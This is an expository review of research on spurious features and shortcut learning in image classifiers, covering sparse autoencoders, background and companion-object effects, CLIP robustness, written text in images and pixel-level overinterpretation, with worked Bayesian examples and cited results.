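Concept vectors require someone to name the property first. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find directions in a network's activations without a predefined list of properties. They also address the problem that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated properties.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* gives superposition as a leading explanation for this mixing. Under superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. For example, two neurons might represent three concepts, with values of (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for stitching and (0.71, 0.71) for water. The first neuron then responds to both fur and water, so the photographs that activate it include both. The network can still tell the three concepts apart as long as fur and stitching rarely appear together.

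A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes its two parts. An encoder turns the vector $x_i$ into a longer list of numbers $h_{ij}$, most of them zero, and a decoder uses these to rebuild the vector as $\hat x_i=\sum_j h_{ij}d_j$, where each $d_j$ is a learned direction. Training minimises

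$$L=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{H}|h_{ij}|$$

over $M$ pictures and $H$ directions. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vectors. The second, with strength $\lambda$, penalises using many directions at once. In the example, the autoencoder could rebuild (0.71, 0.71) from water at strength 1, or from fur and stitching at 0.71 each. Both are exact, but the second costs 1.42 instead of 1, so training favours water. Nothing in the formula requires a direction to match a concept that people have a word for, though many seem to.

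In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to switch off shortcut features in two tasks. The first was to tell malignant from benign skin tumours. Half of the benign training pictures contained a coloured bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones did. The second was to sort landbirds from waterbirds, with 95% of the training birds on the matching background.

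The researchers trained an autoencoder on the penultimate layer of each classifier, then measured how closely each of the autoencoder's features tracked the presence of the bandage or background. They set the top 1% of features to zero, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the unchanged final layer. With 25 labelled pictures from each of the four groups, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5% to 74.9% for tumours and from 67.9% to 83.3% for birds. AlexNet's results were weaker, rising from 38.6% to 52.8% for tumours and from 20.2% to 41.2% for birds, and two existing methods did better for birds.

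In this study, changing a classifier's internal features changed its predictions. This is the most direct evidence in the recent studies that a network had used a shortcut. It is less clear that the autoencoder separated the shortcut neatly. Accuracy stayed about level until the researchers had switched off more than 70% of the features, so many of those features can't have mattered much to the label. The study also reports no comparison with switching off random features.

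*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that blurring the image regions where selected features of an aircraft classifier were active lowered the evidence for the predicted class more than blurring random regions did. But suppressing the features themselves had a much smaller effect and left the final predictions unchanged. The classifier apparently also used other information from those regions.

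### A language model as auditor

A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of features, too many for people to inspect easily. Fel and colleagues gave part of the inspection to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic that can read images. The classifier's task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, and in the training set every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

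The researchers trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray encoder, and kept the 120 features that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung. For each feature, they showed Claude the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted, and asked it to score how spurious the feature was from 0 to 10. They explained the problem with the drains in one version of the instructions, and in the other they asked only for cues that were not evidence of the disease, without mentioning drains.

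With the general instructions, Claude gave 38 features a score of 8 or more. They included drains, but also heart-monitor electrodes, printed text and the borders of the image.

Fel and colleagues used these features to estimate a group of directions, then trained a new final layer with a penalty for relying on those directions. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with an ordinary final layer and 56.0% with one trained on balanced data. With Claude's features, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. Relying less on the directions as a group therefore changed the predictions, but the experiment can't confirm Claude's description of any one feature because it didn't switch the features off one at a time.

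The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Claude never saw the drain labels, but the researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays from which they estimated the directions, and to choose the training settings.

### Cues found without opening the network

Many companies offer classifiers that return only probabilities, with no access to neurons or gradients. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) adapts feature visualisation to these classifiers by searching through descriptions instead of pixels. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns a probability for the target class. The program compares this probability with recent ones and prompts the language model to make either a small or a large change to the description. The search for one class can take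 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, which adds up to over four hours.

The program also splits successful descriptions into words, generates an image from each word alone and ranks the words by the probability their images produce. For a ResNet-50, images of water, waves and sea animals often triggered "snorkel" even without a snorkel in them. For a vision transformer, scenes of people typing triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible.

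The method includes a causal test, because changing the description changes the classifier's output. But a new description changes many things in the generated picture at once, and a picture of "water" may also contain beaches or swimmers. The threshold for a successful description was also low in these searches, at a probability of 1%. Carnemolla and colleagues did not add or remove a cue in a real photograph and rerun the classifier, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

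The researchers checked the cues by retraining. For the bird task, their program had named "branch" as a cue for landbirds and "water" as a cue for waterbirds. They used such words to find training pictures in which the cue and the label disagreed, then trained a new classifier that gave those pictures more weight. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the researchers used the true group labels. The words had identified the right imbalance in the data, but this check required the training pictures, which the search for cues does not need.

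A search through words also works poorly for cues that have no good name. Carnemolla and colleagues give the example of "howler monkey", whose ImageNet photographs often contain dense foliage with subtle patterns of texture and shape. Rewording the description barely changed the probability, and the search moved between descriptions without converging.

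## Backgrounds, companion objects and written words used as evidence

Howler monkeys in ImageNet usually appear with dense foliage, snorkels with water, and landbirds with branches. One explanation for irrelevant labels is that a classifier learns to use whatever accompanied an object in its training pictures. On this view, the accompanying feature is real evidence for the label as long as the two keep appearing together, so a network that uses it is not malfunctioning.

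### When context is good evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection contains equally many waterbirds and landbirds. The bird's visible shape points to the right group in 80% of the photographs, and the background matches the group in 95%. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two groups once both clues are known:

$$\frac{P(W\mid s,b)}{P(L\mid s,b)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(s\mid W)}{P(s\mid L)}\times\frac{P(b\mid W)}{P(b\mid L)}$$

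Here $W$ and $L$ stand for waterbird and landbird, $s$ for shape and $b$ for background. The formula assumes that shape and background vary independently within each group. For a bird with a landbird's shape on water, the odds that it is a waterbird are 1 × 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, a probability of about 83%. That conclusion is correct in this collection, because about 83 of every 100 such photographs show waterbirds.

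When the background and the bird's shape suggest different labels, a classifier that follows the rule uses the background. It is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier that uses only the bird's shape. The correlation would break if, in new photographs, half the birds of each group stood on water and half on land. The first classifier's accuracy would then drop to 50%, while the second's would stay at 80%.

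Training pushes a network towards the first kind of classifier because the cross-entropy loss is lowest, on average, when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum, so a final layer can apply the rule by adding −1.39 for the shape and 2.94 for the water. The two logits then differ by about 1.56, which gives the same 83%.

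The result depends heavily on how reliable the evidence from the object is. If the shape indicated the correct class in 99% of the photographs, the odds for the same picture would be 19/99, and "landbird" would be the more likely label, with a probability of about 84%. Context should therefore change labels mostly when the object is small, hidden, oddly posed or easy to confuse with another class.

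### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) looked for companion objects that networks use, without first guessing what those objects might be. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning one trained on pictures with small changes chosen to make it fail. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise.

For each class, they ranked the 2,048 neurons of the penultimate layer by

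$$I_{c,j}=\bar a_{c,j}\,w_{c,j}$$

where $\bar a_{c,j}$ is the mean activation of neuron $j$ over the training pictures that the network assigned to class $c$, and $w_{c,j}$ is the neuron's weight for that class. The product is the neuron's average contribution to the class's logit. They kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, 1,160 in all. The classes were not a random sample, because the researchers had picked those on which several models were most or least accurate.

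For each neuron, five online workers then judged whether it responded to part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps of the active regions, and copies of the pictures that the researchers had altered to activate it further. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, meaning that they were separate objects or background, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious.

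To test whether other networks use these features, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training pictures of the class that activated each neuron most. The neuron's activation map served as a soft mask, with values near 1 where the feature was. In a second survey, workers confirmed for 152 of the 160 spurious features that the masks marked the same thing in the least active of these pictures as in the most active. The researchers then added random noise inside the mask:

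$$x'=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $z$ the noise, $m$ the mask and $\sigma$ the noise strength. They set $\sigma$ to 0.25 to keep the content recognisable, and they used noise instead of black patches because ImageNet networks were not trained on pictures with black regions.

Adding noise to the fingers in "band aid" pictures lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 41.54 percentage points, equivalent to 27 of the 65 pictures. Accuracy fell by 46.15 points when the noise covered the other keys around a "space bar", and by 32.31 points when it covered the food on a "plate". For "drake", a male duck, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points with noise on spurious regions such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points with noise on core regions such as the head.

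But noise is also an unusual input, though milder than a black patch. It may spoil the features the network computes for the neighbouring object, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the fingers were evidence for "band aid". The drake result is more convincing because it can be compared with the effect of noise on the bird. Water can cover more of a picture than a duck's head does, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the average size of the disturbance comparable.

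The drake is also an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy at least 20% more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most influential spurious feature with the least influential core one. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

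### Moving the object to another scene

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by replacing the whole background. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. Pasting leaves visible edges, so they compared two pasted versions, one with backgrounds from the same class as the object and one with backgrounds from a random class. ResNet-50 classified 82.3% of the first version correctly and 76.3% of the second. Across the ImageNet-trained networks they tested, the gap was 6 to 14 percentage points.

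The backgrounds alone were also informative. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed labelled 40% to 50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects could be mislabelled as the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because it counts an object if even one of the available backgrounds misleads the network. But a single background could still mislead a network about many objects. The most effective insect scene made a network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

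They also estimated that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures, meaning that they labelled the original correctly but failed when the object was placed in a random scene. Cutting and pasting the objects may have caused some of those failures, so 35% is probably too high.

More accurate networks tended to extract more information from backgrounds but lost less accuracy when the background changed. These findings are compatible because a network with better evidence from the object can learn more about scenes and still classify the image by the object when the two conflict.

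A much larger experiment varied how badly the scene fits the object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with plausible scenery and pasted in objects from other classes. They measured how far each new object's class was from the original's by comparing the two classes' weights in ten trained classifiers, counting classes with similar weights as close.

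All 35 models tested, including CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew, losing 9 to 19 points between the closest pairings and the most distant. Placing objects on plain or noisy backgrounds instead of their original scenes lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points.

After the object was removed and the gap filled in, six representative models choosing from 1,000 classes still named the object's class in 13.3% of cases on average. Traces of the object's outline may have survived the filling-in and helped a little. About a quarter of the models' wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's.

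For a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance instead of falling. The shape of the curve also changed when Bersch and colleagues measured distance by the meaning of the class names rather than by classifier weights. So "unrelated background" here means unrelated as measured by the weights of trained classifiers, and people may judge differently what belongs in a kitchen or a forest.

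### Noise on the object and noise around it

These experiments show that backgrounds matter, but not whether they matter more than the object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues compared the two directly in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in 10 classes, and had workers outline the object in each. They then added noise either inside or outside the outline, at seven strengths and ten times per strength, for about 350,000 trials per model.

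Their measure of relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

where $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the result is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A positive value means that the object matters more, and −1 and 1 are the extremes. The denominator is there because a network that scores close to 0% or 100% under both kinds of noise has little room for a gap.

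On average, the models were more sensitive to the object than to the background. Many individual pictures were exceptions, especially those of ships and birds. Grad-CAM heatmaps of some of these exceptions highlighted water and coasts in the ship pictures and twigs in the bird pictures.

This looks different from the result of Salient ImageNet, where noise on core and spurious regions did equal damage. Singla and Feizi measured the effect of spurious regions on the pictures where a known spurious feature was most active, while Moayeri and colleagues took pictures from 20 ImageNet classes whether or not the background was informative. Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to the whole object instead of just the parts that a few neurons respond to. Their result is therefore a better guide to ordinary pictures, while Salient ImageNet's is a better guide to pictures with a strong spurious feature.

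Moayeri and colleagues also found that adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest foreground sensitivity of all the groups they tested. Singla and Feizi used such a network to find their spurious features, so ordinary networks may rely on fewer spurious features than its neurons indicate, although the noise tests used ordinary networks.

### The companion without the object

A simpler test uses a photograph that contains only the companion object, with no noise or pasted edges. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the label when the object is absent. One example is the hummingbird feeder, which is clearly visible in 15% of ImageNet's "hummingbird" training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

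To find such features, the researchers looked at how each neuron's contribution to a class's logit varies across that class's training pictures. They extracted the combinations of neurons whose contributions vary most, which can pick out a subgroup such as hummingbirds at feeders. A person then checked the ten most promising combinations for every ImageNet class, using training pictures, heatmaps and synthetic images, which took about 13 hours. After a second person removed doubtful features, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

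Synthetic images are weak evidence by themselves, so Neuhaus and colleagues searched for real photographs that showed the feature but not the object. Four networks labelled feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". For each of 100 features, they collected 75 photographs in which two people agreed that the object was absent but at least two of the four networks predicted it.

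ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so in some of these errors "hummingbird" may just be the nearest label. But the networks also labeled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird". The missing class can't explain those errors, because "bee" is an ImageNet class and the bees are in plain view.

To compare models, Neuhaus and colleagues calculated how often a genuine picture of the class gets a higher score for that class than a picture of the companion alone. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a modern CNN, scored 0.803 after training on the standard 1,000 classes. It scored 0.910 when it was first trained on the larger ImageNet, which has separate classes for objects such as bird feeders and flags. A vision transformer first trained as a CLIP model on two billion captioned web images scored 0.912. The photographs were chosen because they mislead networks,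 so these scores rank the models but don't show how common the errors are.

Different networks tend to have trouble with the same classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy on each class drops when its usual spurious features are missing, and found an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of the 89 models tested. Neuhaus and colleagues likewise concluded that the problem comes mainly from the training set. The size of the effect varies between networks, however. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding noise to a background feature of "loggerhead", a sea turtle, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 73.8 points and a vision transformer's by 30.8.

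### Chest X-rays from another hospital

Neuhaus and colleagues also describe a well-known medical case. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did badly on X-rays from other hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital each training image came from.

Bayes' rule shows why recognizing the hospital would help a network predict pneumonia during training. Suppose that 30% of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and 2% of another's do. Before the network has used any information from the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are about 0.43 for an X-ray from the first hospital and 0.02 for one from the second, a ratio of 21 to 1. The same cue would help on test images from these two hospitals, so the network's reliance on it would be revealed only by images from elsewhere, where the cue carries no information about the patient.

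*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) mentions the small markers that show the patient's left side on an X-ray. These differ between hospitals and between wards, so they can reveal where the image was taken. The patient's position is another cue, because people who are X-rayed lying on their backs tend to be sicker. Tubes and pacemakers are often easier to detect than the disease they accompany.

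Testing a classifier at another hospital can show that something is wrong, but not which feature is causing the problem, because patients, machines and markers all change at once. Cooke and colleagues therefore built RoentMod, an image generator that adds one disease to a real X-ray and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. They used it to look for a less obvious shortcut, in which a classifier treats one disease as evidence for another. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six diseases used in the main test, the requested disease was present in 89% to 99% of images.

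The researchers took X-rays with no reported disease, added one disease to each and ran four existing models on the images before and after. In all four, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. When they added a lung mass, for example, the model Ark+ raised its predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles. In another model, ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles.

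The image editor, RoentMod, may have caused some of these changes in prediction. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images to which RoentMod was supposed to add some other disease, and in 92% of those to which it added fluid in the lungs. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was right. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the edits may include changes too subtle for people to see. But unintended edits don't easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs should change the prediction for a hernia.

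Sick patients often have several diseases, so one disease can be real evidence for another. But a radiologist checking for a hernia needs the model to detect the hernia itself, rather than general signs of illness. Training on edited images reduced the effect but overcorrected somewhat, so the new model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

### Animals in unusual places

Web images show objects in many more settings than ImageNet does, so training on them might break some of these correlations. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested this with CounterAnimal, a set of 13,100 wildlife photographs from iNaturalist whose backgrounds they labelled by hand. For each kind of animal, they compared the backgrounds on which one CLIP model was most and least accurate, and kept the 45 kinds with a clear difference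 in accuracy. That model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet usually lost less accuracy, but the comparison puts CLIP at a disadvantage because the researchers chose the photographs by a CLIP model's errors. An earlier version of the study, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, had concluded that the ImageNet networks were more robust than CLIP. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report results on CounterAnimal-I, a counterpart designed to capture the spurious features of ImageNet models. The table gives the drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds on each set.

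| Model | Trained on | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose CounterAnimal) | 400 million web images | 30.18 points | 19.71 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's web images | 16.52 points | 17.10 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web images | 15.10 points | 14.12 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 9.99 points | 18.42 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.37 points | 27.74 points |
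| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.65 points | 12.67 points |

On CounterAnimal, OpenAI's smaller CLIP model loses 6.5 points more than the ImageNet transformer of the same design, but on the counterpart set it loses slightly less. The ranking depends mostly on which model's mistakes the researchers used to pick the photographs, so neither set shows that one kind of training is more robust. CLIP's losses are large on both sets.

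Researchers also dispute how much of the loss comes from the background. The polar bears on grass are different bears from those on snow, and they may also be further away or in other poses. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used masks to isolate the main object, which significantly improved accuracy on CounterAnimal and several similar collections. This suggests that the background causes some of the loss, although cropping a picture to the mask can also enlarge the animal, which may itself improve accuracy.

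Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that the background explains little of the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs. They blocked groups of similar image patches inside a CLIP model to see which groups supported its answer, then checked whether those patches lay on the animal or the background. The model mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of errors they attributed to the background was almost the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as by labelling a jaguar "cheetah".

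Their method probably understates the role of the background. A jaguar and a cheetah look alike, so the animal is strong evidence for both labels, and a little grass could determine which one the classifier picks. The heatmap for "cheetah" would still highlight the cat, and the method would count the error as a confusion between species. By Bayes' rule, context should matter most when the animal fits both labels almost equally well.

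Experiments that keep the animal fixed avoid the problem. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on birds placed against matching and conflicting backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar test with an image editor, which placed objects from 33 classes into 20 settings each. CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.78 points less accurate on the edited pictures than on the originals. Accuracy fell by more than 50 points for three classes and hardly at all for three others. People rated the editor 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the objects, according to a supplement to the published version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026). But the comparison included no edited pictures with typical backgrounds, so the editing itself may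 account for some of the 23.78-point drop.

### More data, larger models and fuller captions

More web data does not reliably solve the problem. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP models of the same design on CounterAnimal. The model trained on 400 million images lost 20.94 points, and the one trained on two billion images from the same source lost 20.00. With two billion images from a more carefully filtered collection, the loss was 14.42 points. Larger models also did better, and the largest one trained on the less carefully filtered two billion images lost 10.61 points.

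Wang and colleagues tested whether captions that mention the background make CLIP more robust, since such captions could help a model learn that "snow" and "polar bear" are separate things. They used an artificial dataset in which each of nine kinds of object usually had a background of one colour, and fine-tuned CLIP on captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the colour. When the colours changed, neither version was clearly more robust than a model trained in the ordinary way with labels. They also proved, for a simplified model, that training with CLIP's objective leads the model to rely on a background feature if it is prominent, varies little and almost always accompanies the object.

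Recent models still depend on context. DINOv3 relied on it in *Stranger Things*, and CLIP followed the same downward trend as the other models in Bersch and colleagues' November 2026 experiment. Chatbots that can read images may do somewhat better, but the evidence is old. LLaVA 1.5, an open model built on a CLIP encoder, lost 9.97 points on an easier version of CounterAnimal with 20 possible answers per picture.

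### Words in the picture

Models trained on captions are also more likely than ordinary ImageNet models to misclassify an object when words in the picture name something else, because they learn to read. The caption of a photograph of a shop sign often repeats the words on the sign, so a model that can read them will match pictures to captions better.

Printing the word "piano" on a mug can change how CLIP classifies a photograph of it. In this example, the numbers are again invented. Without the word, CLIP's cosine similarity might be 0.28 for "A photo of a mug" and 0.20 for "A photo of a piano". If the word raises the piano similarity to 0.31 and leaves the mug similarity at 0.28, the piano leads by 0.03. At CLIP's maximum scale factor, that lead gives "piano" a probability of about 95% if these are the only candidates.

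The copyright tag on the PASCAL VOC horse images was also text, but the classifier only needed to recognise it as a pattern that happened to appear with horses. A model that can read text can be misled by a word even if that word never appeared near the object in training.

*From What to How* (2025) compared this weakness with others by looking for internal components of CLIP models that contributed unexpectedly to confident predictions. It identified over 220 failure cases. Some came from written text or spurious visual features, and others from ambiguous labels such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. The study then measured how well the models separated true pictures of a class from misleading ones. CLIP handled spurious visual features better than linear classifiers but was significantly worse on pictures with written text and on ambiguous labels. Larger CLIP models did better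 overall, and more detailed label descriptions helped, particularly against written text.

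## Predictive pixel patterns that people cannot recognise

People can point to feeders, branches and printed words in a photograph, but a network may also use patterns that nobody would notice or have a name for, as long as they help to predict the labels. On this account, much of what a classifier relies on does predict the labels but means nothing to people, so an odd label can have a cause that no one would recognise in the picture. Some of the evidence comes from deleting nearly all of a photograph, and some from adding changes too faint to see.

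### How few pixels a network needs

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a picture on which a network keeps its answer. (The first author is Brandon Carter of MIT, not the Carter who worked on activation atlases.) A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau$$

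Here $f_c$ is the network's probability for class $c$, $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ masked, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.9. Masked pixels take the average value over all images, so they look like a flat, neutral colour.

To find such a set, a program tries masking each pixel in turn, then masks the one whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked, then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

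As an invented example, suppose a picture has four pixels, which add 4, 2, −1 and −2 to the lead of "lynx" over the only other class. The whole picture gives a lead of 3, which softmax converts to 95.3% confidence. The program masks the −2 pixel and then the −1 pixel, which raises the confidence to 99.8%. It then masks the 2 pixel and finally the 4 pixel. When it restores the pixels in reverse order, the 4 pixel comes back first and alone gives 98.2%, which is above the 90% threshold. Confidence is higher for this quarter of the picture than for the whole because the two pixels that lowered the lead are still masked.

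This search is too slow for large pictures. Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, processes pictures of 89,401 pixels, and masking the pixels one by one would require about 4 billion runs of the network for a single picture. Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates the effect of masking each pixel in a single calculation, and masked 100 pixels per step, for a total of about 900 steps. Running the network on the final set confirms that it is sufficient, although a smaller one may exist.

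On average, Inception v3 needed only 9.14% of an ImageNet picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". In a sample of 1,000 pictures, these pixels clustered along the borders, although the labelled object is usually near the centre. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for a network's high confidence in a class based on regions where people see nothing relevant.

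People can recognise some of the reported patterns. The pixels that sufficed for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those for "pizza" followed the plate and the table. These are ordinary spurious features. The pixels of plain sky that sufficed for "traffic light" are a better example of a pattern people cannot recognise.

The clustering at the borders may also come partly from the search. The supplement to *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* describes tests on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels wide in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. In these tests, the gradient version chose mostly border pixels, while the one-by-one version gave a different pattern. For one network, even the one-by-one version favoured the bottom border, but choosing at random between equally good pixels moved the sets towards the centre. Carter and colleagues correctly reply that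 every set is sufficient, whichever search found it. But a picture can have many sufficient sets, so the network may not normally depend on border pixels more than on the object, even if those pixels can produce the label.

### Nearly full accuracy from a twentieth of the picture

For CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in the one-by-one search, about 51 per picture, and set the rest to zero. They ran the original networks on these pictures. They also trained networks from scratch on masked training pictures and tested them on masked test pictures.

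| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | New network, selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 92.49% | 9.98% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 94.96% | 10.08% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 92.60% | 10.02% | 53.66% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy on the selected pixels and were slightly more confident than on full pictures. Four people classified 19.2% of such pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Colour probably helped them a little, since blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and to 68.2% with half.

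Overconfidence explains only a small part of why so few pixels are enough for a confident classification. Recalibrating a ResNet18 so that its confidence better matched its accuracy raised the average share of pixels needed for 99% confidence from 2.53% to 3.54%.

The new networks did about as well on selected pixels as ordinary networks do on full pictures, so Carter and colleagues concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, not just quirks of one network. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 scored 71.4% on a selected tenth of each picture, compared with 77.2% for the original on full pictures. In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter describes overinterpretation as a problem of the datasets.

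### Masks that give away the answer

This inference has a gap. The program chose the pixels in each test picture using a network that had already processed the whole picture and usually classified it correctly, so the positions of the chosen pixels could reveal the class even if their colours did not.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a simple example. Suppose that a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and an attribution method masks the object. A new network trained on the masked pictures can get every answer right by looking at where the hole is. They separate the two sources of information as follows:

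$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the picture after masking and filling. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, which is what researchers want to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would still add once the filled picture is known. If the filling makes the holes obvious, the third term is zero and does not offset the information leaked by the mask's shape.

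Carter and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with one fixed colour, which makes most masks easy to reconstruct. Rong and colleagues estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours and added noise, so that a network could not easily distinguish the filled pixels from the original ones. They found that information leaking through the mask significantly affected tests of popular attribution methods on real pictures.

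*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal criterion for label leakage. A selector is free of label leakage if, once the values of the selected features are known, also knowing that the selector chose those features does not change the probability of any label. A selector that consults a trained classifier can easily fail this test.

As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class the network predicted rather than the true class, so the selection added no information about the true class of pictures the network misclassified. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved in *Don't be fooled* that an explanation built this way cannot, on average, predict the true label better than the whole input does. It can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is, as in the four-pixel example.

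But the precaution does not rule out a large leak. The original ResNet18 classified about 95% of test pictures correctly, so a network that only read the original's answer from the mask would also score about 95%, close to the 94.96% that the new network scored.

One ResNet18 labelled its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, scored only 25.8% on them. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. If 51 pixels contained strong general evidence for "frog", one might expect other good frog classifiers to respond to it. The result is not decisive, because pictures with so many missing pixels are unlike anything in those networks' training data. Carter and colleagues interpret it as a sign that networks can learn many different rules from CIFAR-10.

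The new networks also did not learn rules that work on normal pictures. The ResNets trained on selected pixels scored only about 21% on full pictures, although this input was also unlike their training data. Training a network on the masks alone, with all the colours removed, would be a more direct check, but the study does not report such a test.

This objection does not affect the finding about sufficiency, because that network was trained normally and did not need to learn anything from the masks. Nor does it affect the result for random pixels, whose positions carry no information about the class. New networks reached 50% to 54% accuracy on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels, about five times the rate for guessing, so scattered pixels do contain a good deal of usable signal. It is still unproven that 5% of the pixels carry nearly as much evidence as the whole picture.

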